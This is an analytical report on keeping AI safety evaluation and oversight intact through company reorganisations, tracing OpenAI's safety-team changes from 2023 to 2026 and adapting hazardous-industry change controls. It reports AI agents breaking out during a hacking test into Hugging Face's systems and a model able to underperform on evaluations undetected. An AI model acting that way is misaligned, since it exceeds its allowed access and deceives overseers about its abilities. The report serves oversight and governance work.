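# Keeping internal evaluation and oversight working while an AI developer reorganises

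## What internal evaluators and overseers do, and what a reorganisation changes

Companies that train the most capable AI models employ people to find out how dangerous those models are. These employees, the internal evaluation function, test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it does things that nobody asked for, and whether the safeguards around it hold. The oversight function, usually executives and committees, judges the results and can approve, restrict or stop an activity. The company sets out the rules for both in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it measures, at what thresholds it acts and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve such policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

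These companies also replace managers, break up teams, buy other firms and hire fast. After such changes, the tests may continue as before even though nobody is sure who is allowed to act on a bad result, or the people who knew how to interpret the results have left.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the four weeks before the release, it published dated posts on its tests, pauses and judgements, so the release process is unusually easy to follow.

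During training, evaluators monitor the model's behaviour as well as measuring its capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it built up after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra was not involved.) Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text in which a model writes) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and written reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On-call staff therefore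 hold a form of stop authority, the recognised right to halt a training run, an internal deployment or a release. In the same weeks, OpenAI made the larger decisions to stop reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and to keep its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI did not say in the post who inside the company made those decisions.

Capability tests can change the plan just as fast. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude,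 on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The next day it announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses a model itself, often before any public release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, tests for unwanted behaviour that a model has to pass before staff may use it. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming broadly available to employees as a coding agent, with monitoring that pages people who can stop a workload. In its account of this stage, OpenAI does not name the person or committee who judges the blocking tests, so anyone checking whether oversight survived a reorganisation would need to ask who does.

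The rules for releasing a model are the most explicit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators compile their test results in a Capabilities Report, and the company describes the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several functions. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

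OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that the model might have been trained on the material, so they built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI then declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient for release. The post presents that judgement as the company's own and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group.

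Evaluators may have to start their evaluation again after a model is released, because the 2025 framework also covers significant changes in how customers can use it, which can include new features.

### Evidence, judgement and action

Internal evaluation and oversight involve three jobs that people often confuse. Producing evidence means running the tests and recording the results with their uncertainties. Judging means concluding from that evidence whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. Acting means using a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as approving a release.

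OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews every major release but cannot block one. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group gives its assessment to the chief executive, who decides what to do. By contrast, the on-call staff who answer an alarm during training have half an hour to assess it and are expected to act themselves.

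Outside testers are subject to the same confusion. METR ran early tests of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. METR rejected that label in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, saying that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and provided no meaningful oversight. It later helped to judge risk as well as test models. Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, in internal as well as external use, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines that argument, partly on the basis of unredacted drafts. Such a review can embarrass or persuade a company, but it gives the reviewer no decision right.

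Older industries often use a safety case to connect evidence to judgement. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They call the debate on safety cases for frontier AI nascent. In a reorganisation, a written safety case lets a successor see which claims the last decision rested on.

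Some companies keep their evaluators in a central safety team, while others use distributed evaluators, who test models from within a research or product team. Both kinds are employees with a reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. Most outside evaluators get a model for a short period before release. An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the first such partnership, announced in September 2026, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture are to have employee-like access at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later pilot appears narrower than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.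 A reorganisation at the developer doesn't change an embedded evaluator's employer, but it can take away the employees who answered the evaluator's questions.

### What can break

Whether oversight has survived a change comes down to five measures.

- Authority: someone identifiable can still approve, restrict or stop each activity, and colleagues accept that this person can.
- Independence: the people who test and judge do not depend for pay, promotion or employment on those whose project a bad result would delay.
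- Information: results, incidents and plans still reach the people who have to judge them, in time and without softening on the way.
- Knowledge: someone still understands how the tests work, where they mislead and why earlier decisions went as they did.
- Capacity: there are enough people, hours and computing power for the number of models in hand.

Different changes threaten different items on this list, and even the least dramatic, a new reporting line, can do a good deal of harm. The same people run the same tests for a different boss. This puts independence at risk first, then information, because results now pass through other people. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams was to take over the head of safety's role. If that happened as reported, two of the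 three teams that OpenAI pages under its August alarm procedure shared a superior, who was also responsible for the progress of the research that a pause would interrupt. The three teams may therefore provide fewer than three independent views, though this does not show that anyone hesitated to pause a run.

When a company dissolves a team, it hands the team's tasks to others or lets some of them lapse. The company loses some of the team's knowledge when members leave or scatter. Some of the team's authority is also lost when a written rule still assigns a right to a post that no longer exists. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the Head of Preparedness to propose changes to it. If that post disappeared, the damage would be small because six other offices and bodies have the same right, but a right held by only one post would be lost with it.

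A merger or acquisition brings together two companies' thresholds, committees and habits. It mainly disrupts authority, because until someone rules which company's set applies, two people may both believe a decision is theirs, or both believe it is the other's. It disrupts access to information almost as much, because an evaluator who cannot get into the other company's systems cannot test what is running there. The models the buyer acquires may also have passed a weaker test than its own, or no test at all.

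Evaluators may not notice a change of legal form, because their desks, managers and tests stay the same. Meanwhile, the company changes which legal entity owns the models, which board makes the final decisions and what duties its directors owe to investors. This could weaken authority at the top of the company, and could make oversight less independent if the new directors have stronger reasons to favour a launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, places the Safety and Security Committee under the OpenAI board of directors. Its later governance framework places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation and, for European purposes, gives the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversight of the risks it covers. Anyone who relies on the board's power to reverse a release has to know which board holds that power.

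Rapid growth rarely looks like a reorganisation, so companies seldom review it as one. It first strains capacity, because models, training runs and products multiply faster than the people who can assess them. Newcomers lack the knowledge of those who built the tests, and warnings that once went to someone in the same room now have to pass through several departments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI planned for more frequent releases by relying on automated tests, with slower expert studies to check them. This produces more evidence but does not enlarge the committee that has to read it.

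None of these changes has to weaken oversight, and a reorganisation can repair a bad arrangement. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reportedly lost its head of safety and, according to a disputed account, its preparedness team. Within weeks it also widened its monitoring, classified a model as Critical for the first time and paused training, so somebody there still had the authority to stop work.

### Why AI developers are exposed

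AI developers have less time than other hazardous industries to recover from a bad reorganisation. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after stating that it might be Critical, so a post left empty for a month could have been vacant for the whole decision. Changes have continued at the same pace. According to the system card's change log, OpenAI added two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and a line of always-on agents built on Astra a week later. Outside testers also have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with Astra and got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

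The methods are also new, so much of what evaluators know is not yet in any manual. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasted AI with nuclear power, where operators quantify a limited set of accidents, and with medicines, where trials measure effects defined in advance. He argued that AI companies should adopt rough rules early and revise them often. That is probably the best approach available, but it makes keeping the same staff more valuable, because the reasons for each revision are known mostly to the people who made it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

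Evaluators need to read even a good test's results sceptically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. Six days after release, the company added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A new manager who inherits only the scores would miss both the finding and the caution.

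Finally, much of the danger arises before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI says its monitoring before the incident did not cover every training run in which models used tools. An oversight group that meets only to approve launches would have had no reason to examine this work. The governance framework also applies to models that OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Authority to stop internal work therefore depends more than authority over a launch does on custom and particular people, both of which a reorganisation disturbs.

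### How far the evidence reaches

Few cases are documented, most concern OpenAI, and several rest on leaks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the story on 17 August. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputed the report a day later and said the team remained. Both accounts could be partly true if the team kept its name but lost some of its people or tasks. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing who now holds which decision rights.

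OpenAI's posts on Astra are first-hand, but the company chose what to include. They show that it announced a 30-minute rule, but not how often staff have used it or what happened when they did. There is little direct evidence of how mergers, changes of legal form and rapid growth at AI developers affect safety work, and the risks set out above are mostly inferred from how companies write their rules.

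The public record is even thinner for developers other than OpenAI. They do undergo outside testing: METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. But the public can learn very little from a model test about who inside the company could have stopped the release. A developer whose safety staff never appear in the news may have stable oversight, or it may just have had fewer leaks.

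## How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI ran four teams that worked on the long-term or catastrophic risks of its own models. It closed three of them and denies having closed the fourth, Preparedness. Each change moved work and people elsewhere in the company, and outsiders can often only partly trace where they went.

### Three teams that OpenAI closed

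In 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike publicly attributed his resignation to OpenAI putting products ahead of safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

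OpenAI seems not to have given its Superalignment team the computing power it promised. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) cites a Fortune report that the team never got what the company had pledged. Neither TNW nor Obsolete says how much the team received or when the computing power was due, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. Superalignment had well-known leaders and a public mandate, and would have looked healthy on an organisation chart even if it lacked the computing power for its experiments.

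The loss of staff also went beyond any one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) and that only about 16 remained that August. This is his estimate, made four months after he left. He described people giving up one by one, without coordinating, and a list of closed teams would not show that kind of decline.

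OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over part of the team's work. Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

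The third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months by TNW's count, which puts its start at about October 2024. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the closure in February 2026 and said it had given the members other roles. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, while Gizmodo (2026) says only that it seems to have been. The link is loose, because Mission Alignment started about five months after Superalignment ended.

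| Team | Remit | Lifespan | Leader | Where the work and staff went | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | How to build smarter-than-human AI safely | 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both leaders left; TNW gives no destination for the staff | Pledged 20% of its computing power at the start |
| AGI Readiness | Whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Start date unclear; ended October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Part to the chief economist, the rest to other departments | Brundage himself announced the closure |
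| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" | About October 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Members took other roles; Achiam became chief futurist | Confirmed the closure and the new roles |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks, such as hacking, biological threats and models acting on their own | From 2023; in dispute since July 2026 | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Separate senior staff now lead on each kind of risk | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |

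### The heads of Preparedness

Preparedness is the team closest to the internal evaluation function described earlier, and its leadership has changed often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up the team. In July 2024 OpenAI told staff that it had moved him to another job in its research organisation, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then led Preparedness until about late March 2025, when he became, in his own description, an intern on a team working on healthcare.

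OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025, at a salary of up to $555,000. On 3 February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Dylan Scandinaro would join from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Altman said that he and Scandinaro would make changes "across our entire company" (Mint, 2026, *'Things to move fast'*). Scandinaro had stopped leading the team by mid-August.

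| Head of Preparedness | From | Until | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 by Obsolete's dating; Mint says only 2023 | July 2024 | About 7 months, or longer if the team started earlier |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | Late March 2025 | About 8 months |
| No known head | Late March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About 10 months |
| Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | End of July 2026, if the Financial Times has the date right | Just under 6 months |

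Based on these dates, the post had no known holder for roughly a third of the time between December 2023 and July 2026, though OpenAI may have had an acting head it did not name. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had divided preparedness work among several teams, covering capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, and had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The arrangement that drew attention in August 2026 therefore resembles the one OpenAI had described 16 months earlier, which Scandinaro's appointment had interrupted.

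OpenAI announced Scandinaro's arrival but did not publicly announce when any of the three heads left the post. The Information first reported Mądry's move, Quiñonero Candela announced his own about three weeks after changing jobs, and press reports revealed Scandinaro's. Anyone who relied on company announcements would have been wrong for weeks at a time about who ran the team.

The committees above the team changed too. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five technical and security leaders sat on it alboard members. Obsolete found that by April 2025 three of the five had left OpenAI or changed jobs: Mądry, the safety lead Lilian Weng and the alignment lead John Schulman. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, OpenAI's safety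 staff lost authority when the company moved him, even though it filled his post at once.

### The July 2026 change

The most detailed account of the next reorganisation is Zeff's Wired report of 10 July 2026, which draws on a memo to staff from OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. The memo placed the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

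Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since Weng left in 2024. According to TNW, his work included the preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities. If that is right, at least some of the testing associated with Preparedness had already moved under Glaese in July, before any dispute about the team itself.

One reason Mark Chen gave for the reorganisation in his memo was that safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever, because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted by TNW counter that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. According to TNW, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research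 lead.

Other outlets repeated the story, including Bloomberg in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired* (Wong), but they add little corroboration because they relied on Wired's reading of one memo. Mark Chen's statement to Wired is better evidence, because he confirmed on the record that Glaese would lead both research and safety. Wired reports that Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but not that the reorganisation caused it.

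Achiam told colleagues that same week that he would leave after nine years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year. Axios adds, citing Wired, that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were still in a "messy reorganization" in August, so July's reporting lines may not have been final.

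### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks separately, and that OpenAI called this streamlining.

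On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said it had research leaders for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same wording that TNW received. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and went further than OpenAI's statement, saying that, as Engadget understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW printed the denial above its original text and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

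In both accounts, separate senior people are in charge of biological and cyber risk, and the work continues. TNW's article and Engadget's correction both report that Scandinaro left the post. According to TNW, he stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI.

They differ on whether those senior people still form a team. OpenAI's statement gives them a common manager but names no head of Preparedness. It also calls Jain head of safety, whereas the July memo called her interim head. She may have been confirmed in the role, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. The statement doesn't cover whether the three leads share staff and a budget or produce a joint assessment of each model, which matters more than the team's name.

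### What OpenAI kept and lost

The dispute is a test case for the five measures set out earlier. The July changes belong in the same assessment because they involve the same people and reporting lines.

OpenAI's pauses in August showed that it still had the authority to stop work, though it is still unclear who ordered them. TNW writes that under the old structure a named team "owned" the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold. But OpenAI's written rules leave the final decision to the chief executive, so closing Preparedness would have removed expert advisers without changing who made the final decision.

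The leadership of the Safety Advisory Group is a bigger uncertainty. In April 2025 Agarwal was two months into a one-year term as the group's chair, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that she headed all the governance work, including judgements on which safeguards a model needed. Axios does not say whether she was still chair when she left in July 2026.

The safety teams probably became less independent in July, when they came under Glaese, who was also responsible for research. Their independence may have changed little in August. If the July memo still applied, the three risk leads reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese. According to TNW's original article, the leads were inside the teams that ship products, which would make them less independent, but OpenAI's statement contradicts this. It is not known who sets the leads' pay and promotion, and knowing this would settle which account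 is right.

TNW's main concern is that no single team now has all the information. By OpenAI's account, Jain should have it, since all three leads report to her. But a manager who receives three separate reports may still miss a danger that arises from a combination of capabilities, such as a model that can both break into networks and improve itself. Someone has to be responsible for looking across the areas, and OpenAI has not said who is. The problem may predate the reorganisation. In 2025 a former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

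The most visible losses are of knowledge. Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal had worked at OpenAI for about twenty years between them, and all three left or announced their departure within a month. The company kept Jain, who had led safety teams before, and Scandinaro, although he moved to narrower work. It is not known whether those who left wrote down the reasons for earlier decisions. Even so, their departures probably did more harm than anything that happened to Preparedness as a unit, because reassigned staff can still answer questions.

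Neither account gives a headcount for Preparedness before or after the change, so its capacity is unknown. Engadget's original text mentions staff cuts, while TNW writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. In July, Mark Chen described rising demand for the team's work. An earlier sign of that demand was an April 2025 Financial Times report, relayed by Obsolete, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The company rejected that characterisation as unfair.

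### Why the order of events proves no cause

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The company reportedly split up Preparedness at the end of that month, and in early August it slowed Astra because of the model's hacking ability. These dates are consistent both with a critic's view that OpenAI took its safeguards apart just after it had needed them and with a defender's view that it reorganised and then promptly stopped a dangerous model. TNW cautions that the sequence does not prove a connection.

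Some of the failures also began too early for the July change to explain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If those signals came weeks before a break-in in July, staff probably missed at least some of them under the old reporting lines. The reorganisation may still have contributed, since people who expect to change managers may be distracted before the change takes effect.

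The safety departures may also share a cause with the many other departures at OpenAI, so some safety leaders might have left even if nobody had disagreed about safety. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and within about a month it lost its second-in-command, its revenue chief and a former chief operating officer. Business Insider, cited by TNW, counted twelve executives who left in 2026. One person familiar with the changes told Axios that they were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

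Better evidence would be dated records showing who received each early warning, whom they told, and whether either person was changing jobs at the time. Some of this may come out in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the dates of the 80 incidents become public, outsiders could compare the incidents before and after July. But OpenAI widened its monitoring in the summer, so it would have caught more incidents afterwards even if its models behaved no worse.

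### Changes in the autumn

Two further changes in October 2026 affected what OpenAI's safety staff know. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, resigned early in the month and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough. A spokesperson answered that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. The safety reports are the main way outsiders learn what the internal evaluators found, so Robinson's successor will need to know why earlier reports disclosed some results and qualified others. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they dispute this.

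La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Mądry, who had left OpenAI in May to work on how AI could change the economy, announced his return on 19 October, writing that AI progress had entered "a different regime". He was to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said he had asked Mądry to help with questions about the pace and implications of progress and how these should affect OpenAI's strategy.

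Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) predicts that the two men will define which safety controls the most capable models need before release. The posts it quotes are less specific, and neither man gave a formal title. OpenAI has regained the founder of Preparedness and his knowledge of its early years. It has not said whether he can stop a training run, whether he advises the Safety Advisory Group, or how his work relates to Jain's.

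## Listing who decides what, and checking a reorganisation before it takes effect

OpenAI moved its safety work between managers several times without publishing who held each safety decision afterwards. Its staff may have known. A company that keeps a written list of these decisions can look for gaps in a reorganisation while the plan is still on paper, in seven steps:

1. List every decision that lets a dangerous activity go ahead or stops one, including decisions about training and internal use.
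2. Name one holder and one deputy for each decision, by post and by person.
3. Draw the new structure, with the reporting lines of everyone who proposes, advises on or makes these decisions.
4. Compare the old and new structures decision by decision. Look for decisions with no holder, decisions with two, and holders who would approve their own proposals.
5. Repair each defect, and finish any training or handover that the repair needs.
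6. Make the change on an announced date, with a rule for who decides in the meantime.
7. Review the result, and be ready to reverse it.

The sequence adapts *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for chemical plants, oil and gas installations, railways and nuclear sites. HSE's method is to track people's tasks from the old organisation to the new one. Tracking decision rights takes less work and addresses the loss of authority, the failure hardest to see from outside.

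The list should have separate entries for stopping an activity and for restarting it, because the same person should not always do both. It should also include rights that exist only by custom, which managers may not know about. HSE advises companies to involve staff at all levels, because they know how they really do their work. At an AI developer, that means asking the engineer on call at night who she would phone, and whether she would wait for an answer before stopping a run.

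### What the companies' own frameworks assign

A safety framework is the obvious place to start the list of who decides what. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still seems to have been in force in the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing a rewrite of the framework, the company cited it when classifying Astra as Critical.

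The Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases, but OpenAI's framework lets it decide some other matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. If it rules that a model falls outside the framework, the formal review never begins. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

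OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, but the framework does not provide for a deputy, a vacancy or a handover between chairs. A vacancy would do the most damage in an emergency, because the fast-track procedure relies on the chair to arrange an immediate response with the company's leadership. Based on dates a spokesperson gave Obsolete, Agarwal's term as chair would have ended around February 2026. The framework does not name the group's members, so readers cannot use it to find out who succeeded her.

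OpenAI's framework also doesn't specify who orders a halt. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and presumably the chief executive would give that order. The framework doesn't name anyone to approve the start of a training run either.

Under the framework, the group shares its oversight duty with the "safety organization leader". After July 2026, that could mean either Glaese or Jain. OpenAI's staff can presumably ask which one, but a list with names would mean they don't have to ask during an incident.

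A reorganisation can also change the Safety Advisory Group itself without anyone editing the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders, so it may lose members when those leaders change jobs or resign. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance to its next stage. The group "may" review the resulting judgements, which leaves open who decides whether it does.

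Anthropic relies more on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created by its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's 2025 edition, this officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were enough. Anthropic has since replaced that edition, so anyone listing its decisions today should start from the newer text. Having a single officer means everyone knows whom to ask, but the company has to settle who acts when the officer is away and whose view prevails if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

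Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling a dangerous capability went to corporate governance bodies for approval, with several councils given as examples. A council can keep working after any one member leaves. However, that edition did not specify which council made the final decision on a particular model, and Google has since revised the framework. A decision list would need to name one council for each decision and the person who can convene it at short notice.

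### How hazardous industries check a reorganisation

In 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, in the north of England, killed five employees while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised. Inexperienced team leaders, who reported to an overworked area manager, had arranged the cleaning. HSE uses the case to illustrate a problem it has seen at many sites, where companies examine changes to their equipment carefully but changes to their organisation much less so.

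For models at the High level, OpenAI's framework requires a formal process for changing the company's computer systems. More than one person has to approve a change to critical infrastructure, and the company has to keep records and be able to restore the earlier state. The framework has no such process for changing who runs the safety teams.

The practice called management of organisational change fills that gap by assessing how a reorganisation would affect safety before it takes effect. In HSE's version, a company first puts a senior and influential manager in charge of the safety side of the change. It then lists everyone affected, their tasks, the skills each task needs and the time it takes. The list includes emergency duties, even if they aren't part of anyone's daily work. Comparing the old and new organisations shows which tasks the planners have overlooked, who needs training and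 whose workload would become impossible. At Hickson & Welch, such a comparison might have caught the problem with the area manager's workload.

Mapping can miss problems that appear only under pressure, so HSE also recommends scenario assessments, in which staff work through how the new organisation would handle a foreseeable emergency. HSE also wants independent experts to challenge the plan, because enthusiasm, budgets and stress make it hard for the planners to be objective. A company should complete the necessary actions before it moves or cuts staff. It should also start measuring before the change, to have a baseline. HSE suggests early warnings such as overtime and maintenance backlogs. For an AI developer, equivalents might be the number of evaluations waiting for review and the time between a worrying result and a decision.

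HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists the 2003 sheet as core guidance for sites under Britain's major-accident regulations. The sheet describes good practice and is not itself compulsory.

*LC 36*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for inspectors, sets out Licence Condition 36, which applies to holders of a nuclear site licence in Britain. They must have enough money and staff to run their sites safely, and must control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety. They have to classify each change by its significance for safety and document why it is safe. If ONR directs them to halt a change, they must stop and get ONR's consent before resuming.

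Operators compare each change with a "nuclear baseline". ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* defines this as the means by which an operator demonstrates that its structure, staffing and skills are, and remain, sufficient to manage nuclear safety. The baseline includes posts that affect safety only indirectly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) goes further and sets the assumption that every post and every change can affect safety unless the operator demonstrates otherwise. The check can cover even human resources, finance and procurement. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the team that allocates computing power, because evaluators who lose their share of it cannot run their tests.

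ONR tells inspectors to confirm that the people in post can realistically do the work to the required standard, so filling every post on the chart is not enough. It also expects operators to put only suitably qualified and experienced people in baseline roles. By this standard, a company that gives a departed expert's title to the nearest available manager has not filled the role.

ONR is particularly wary of "salami slicing", when an operator splits a major change into small ones and assesses each separately. To prevent this, operators keep a register of proposed changes and assess the combined effect of related ones. The rule also applies to the board, because a change in its composition or knowledge can affect safety as much as a change on the site.

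An AI developer that borrows this method must itself give someone other than the executive who designed the reorganisation the power to delay it. That could be a board committee or a senior manager from another department. Without that power, the company can go ahead even if the check finds a defect.

British banking rules add a requirement for handovers between individual managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank keeps a responsibilities map showing how duties are divided among its senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their own responsibilities. When one manager replaces another, the bank must take reasonable steps to give the newcomer the information they need for the job. The map serves roughly the same purpose as a nuclear operator's baseline, and the handover covers work the outgoing manager left unfinished.

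At an AI developer, the person who judges capability thresholds would write down which tests they distrust, which decisions are pending and what the company has promised regulators or outside evaluators.

### A hypothetical example with eight decisions

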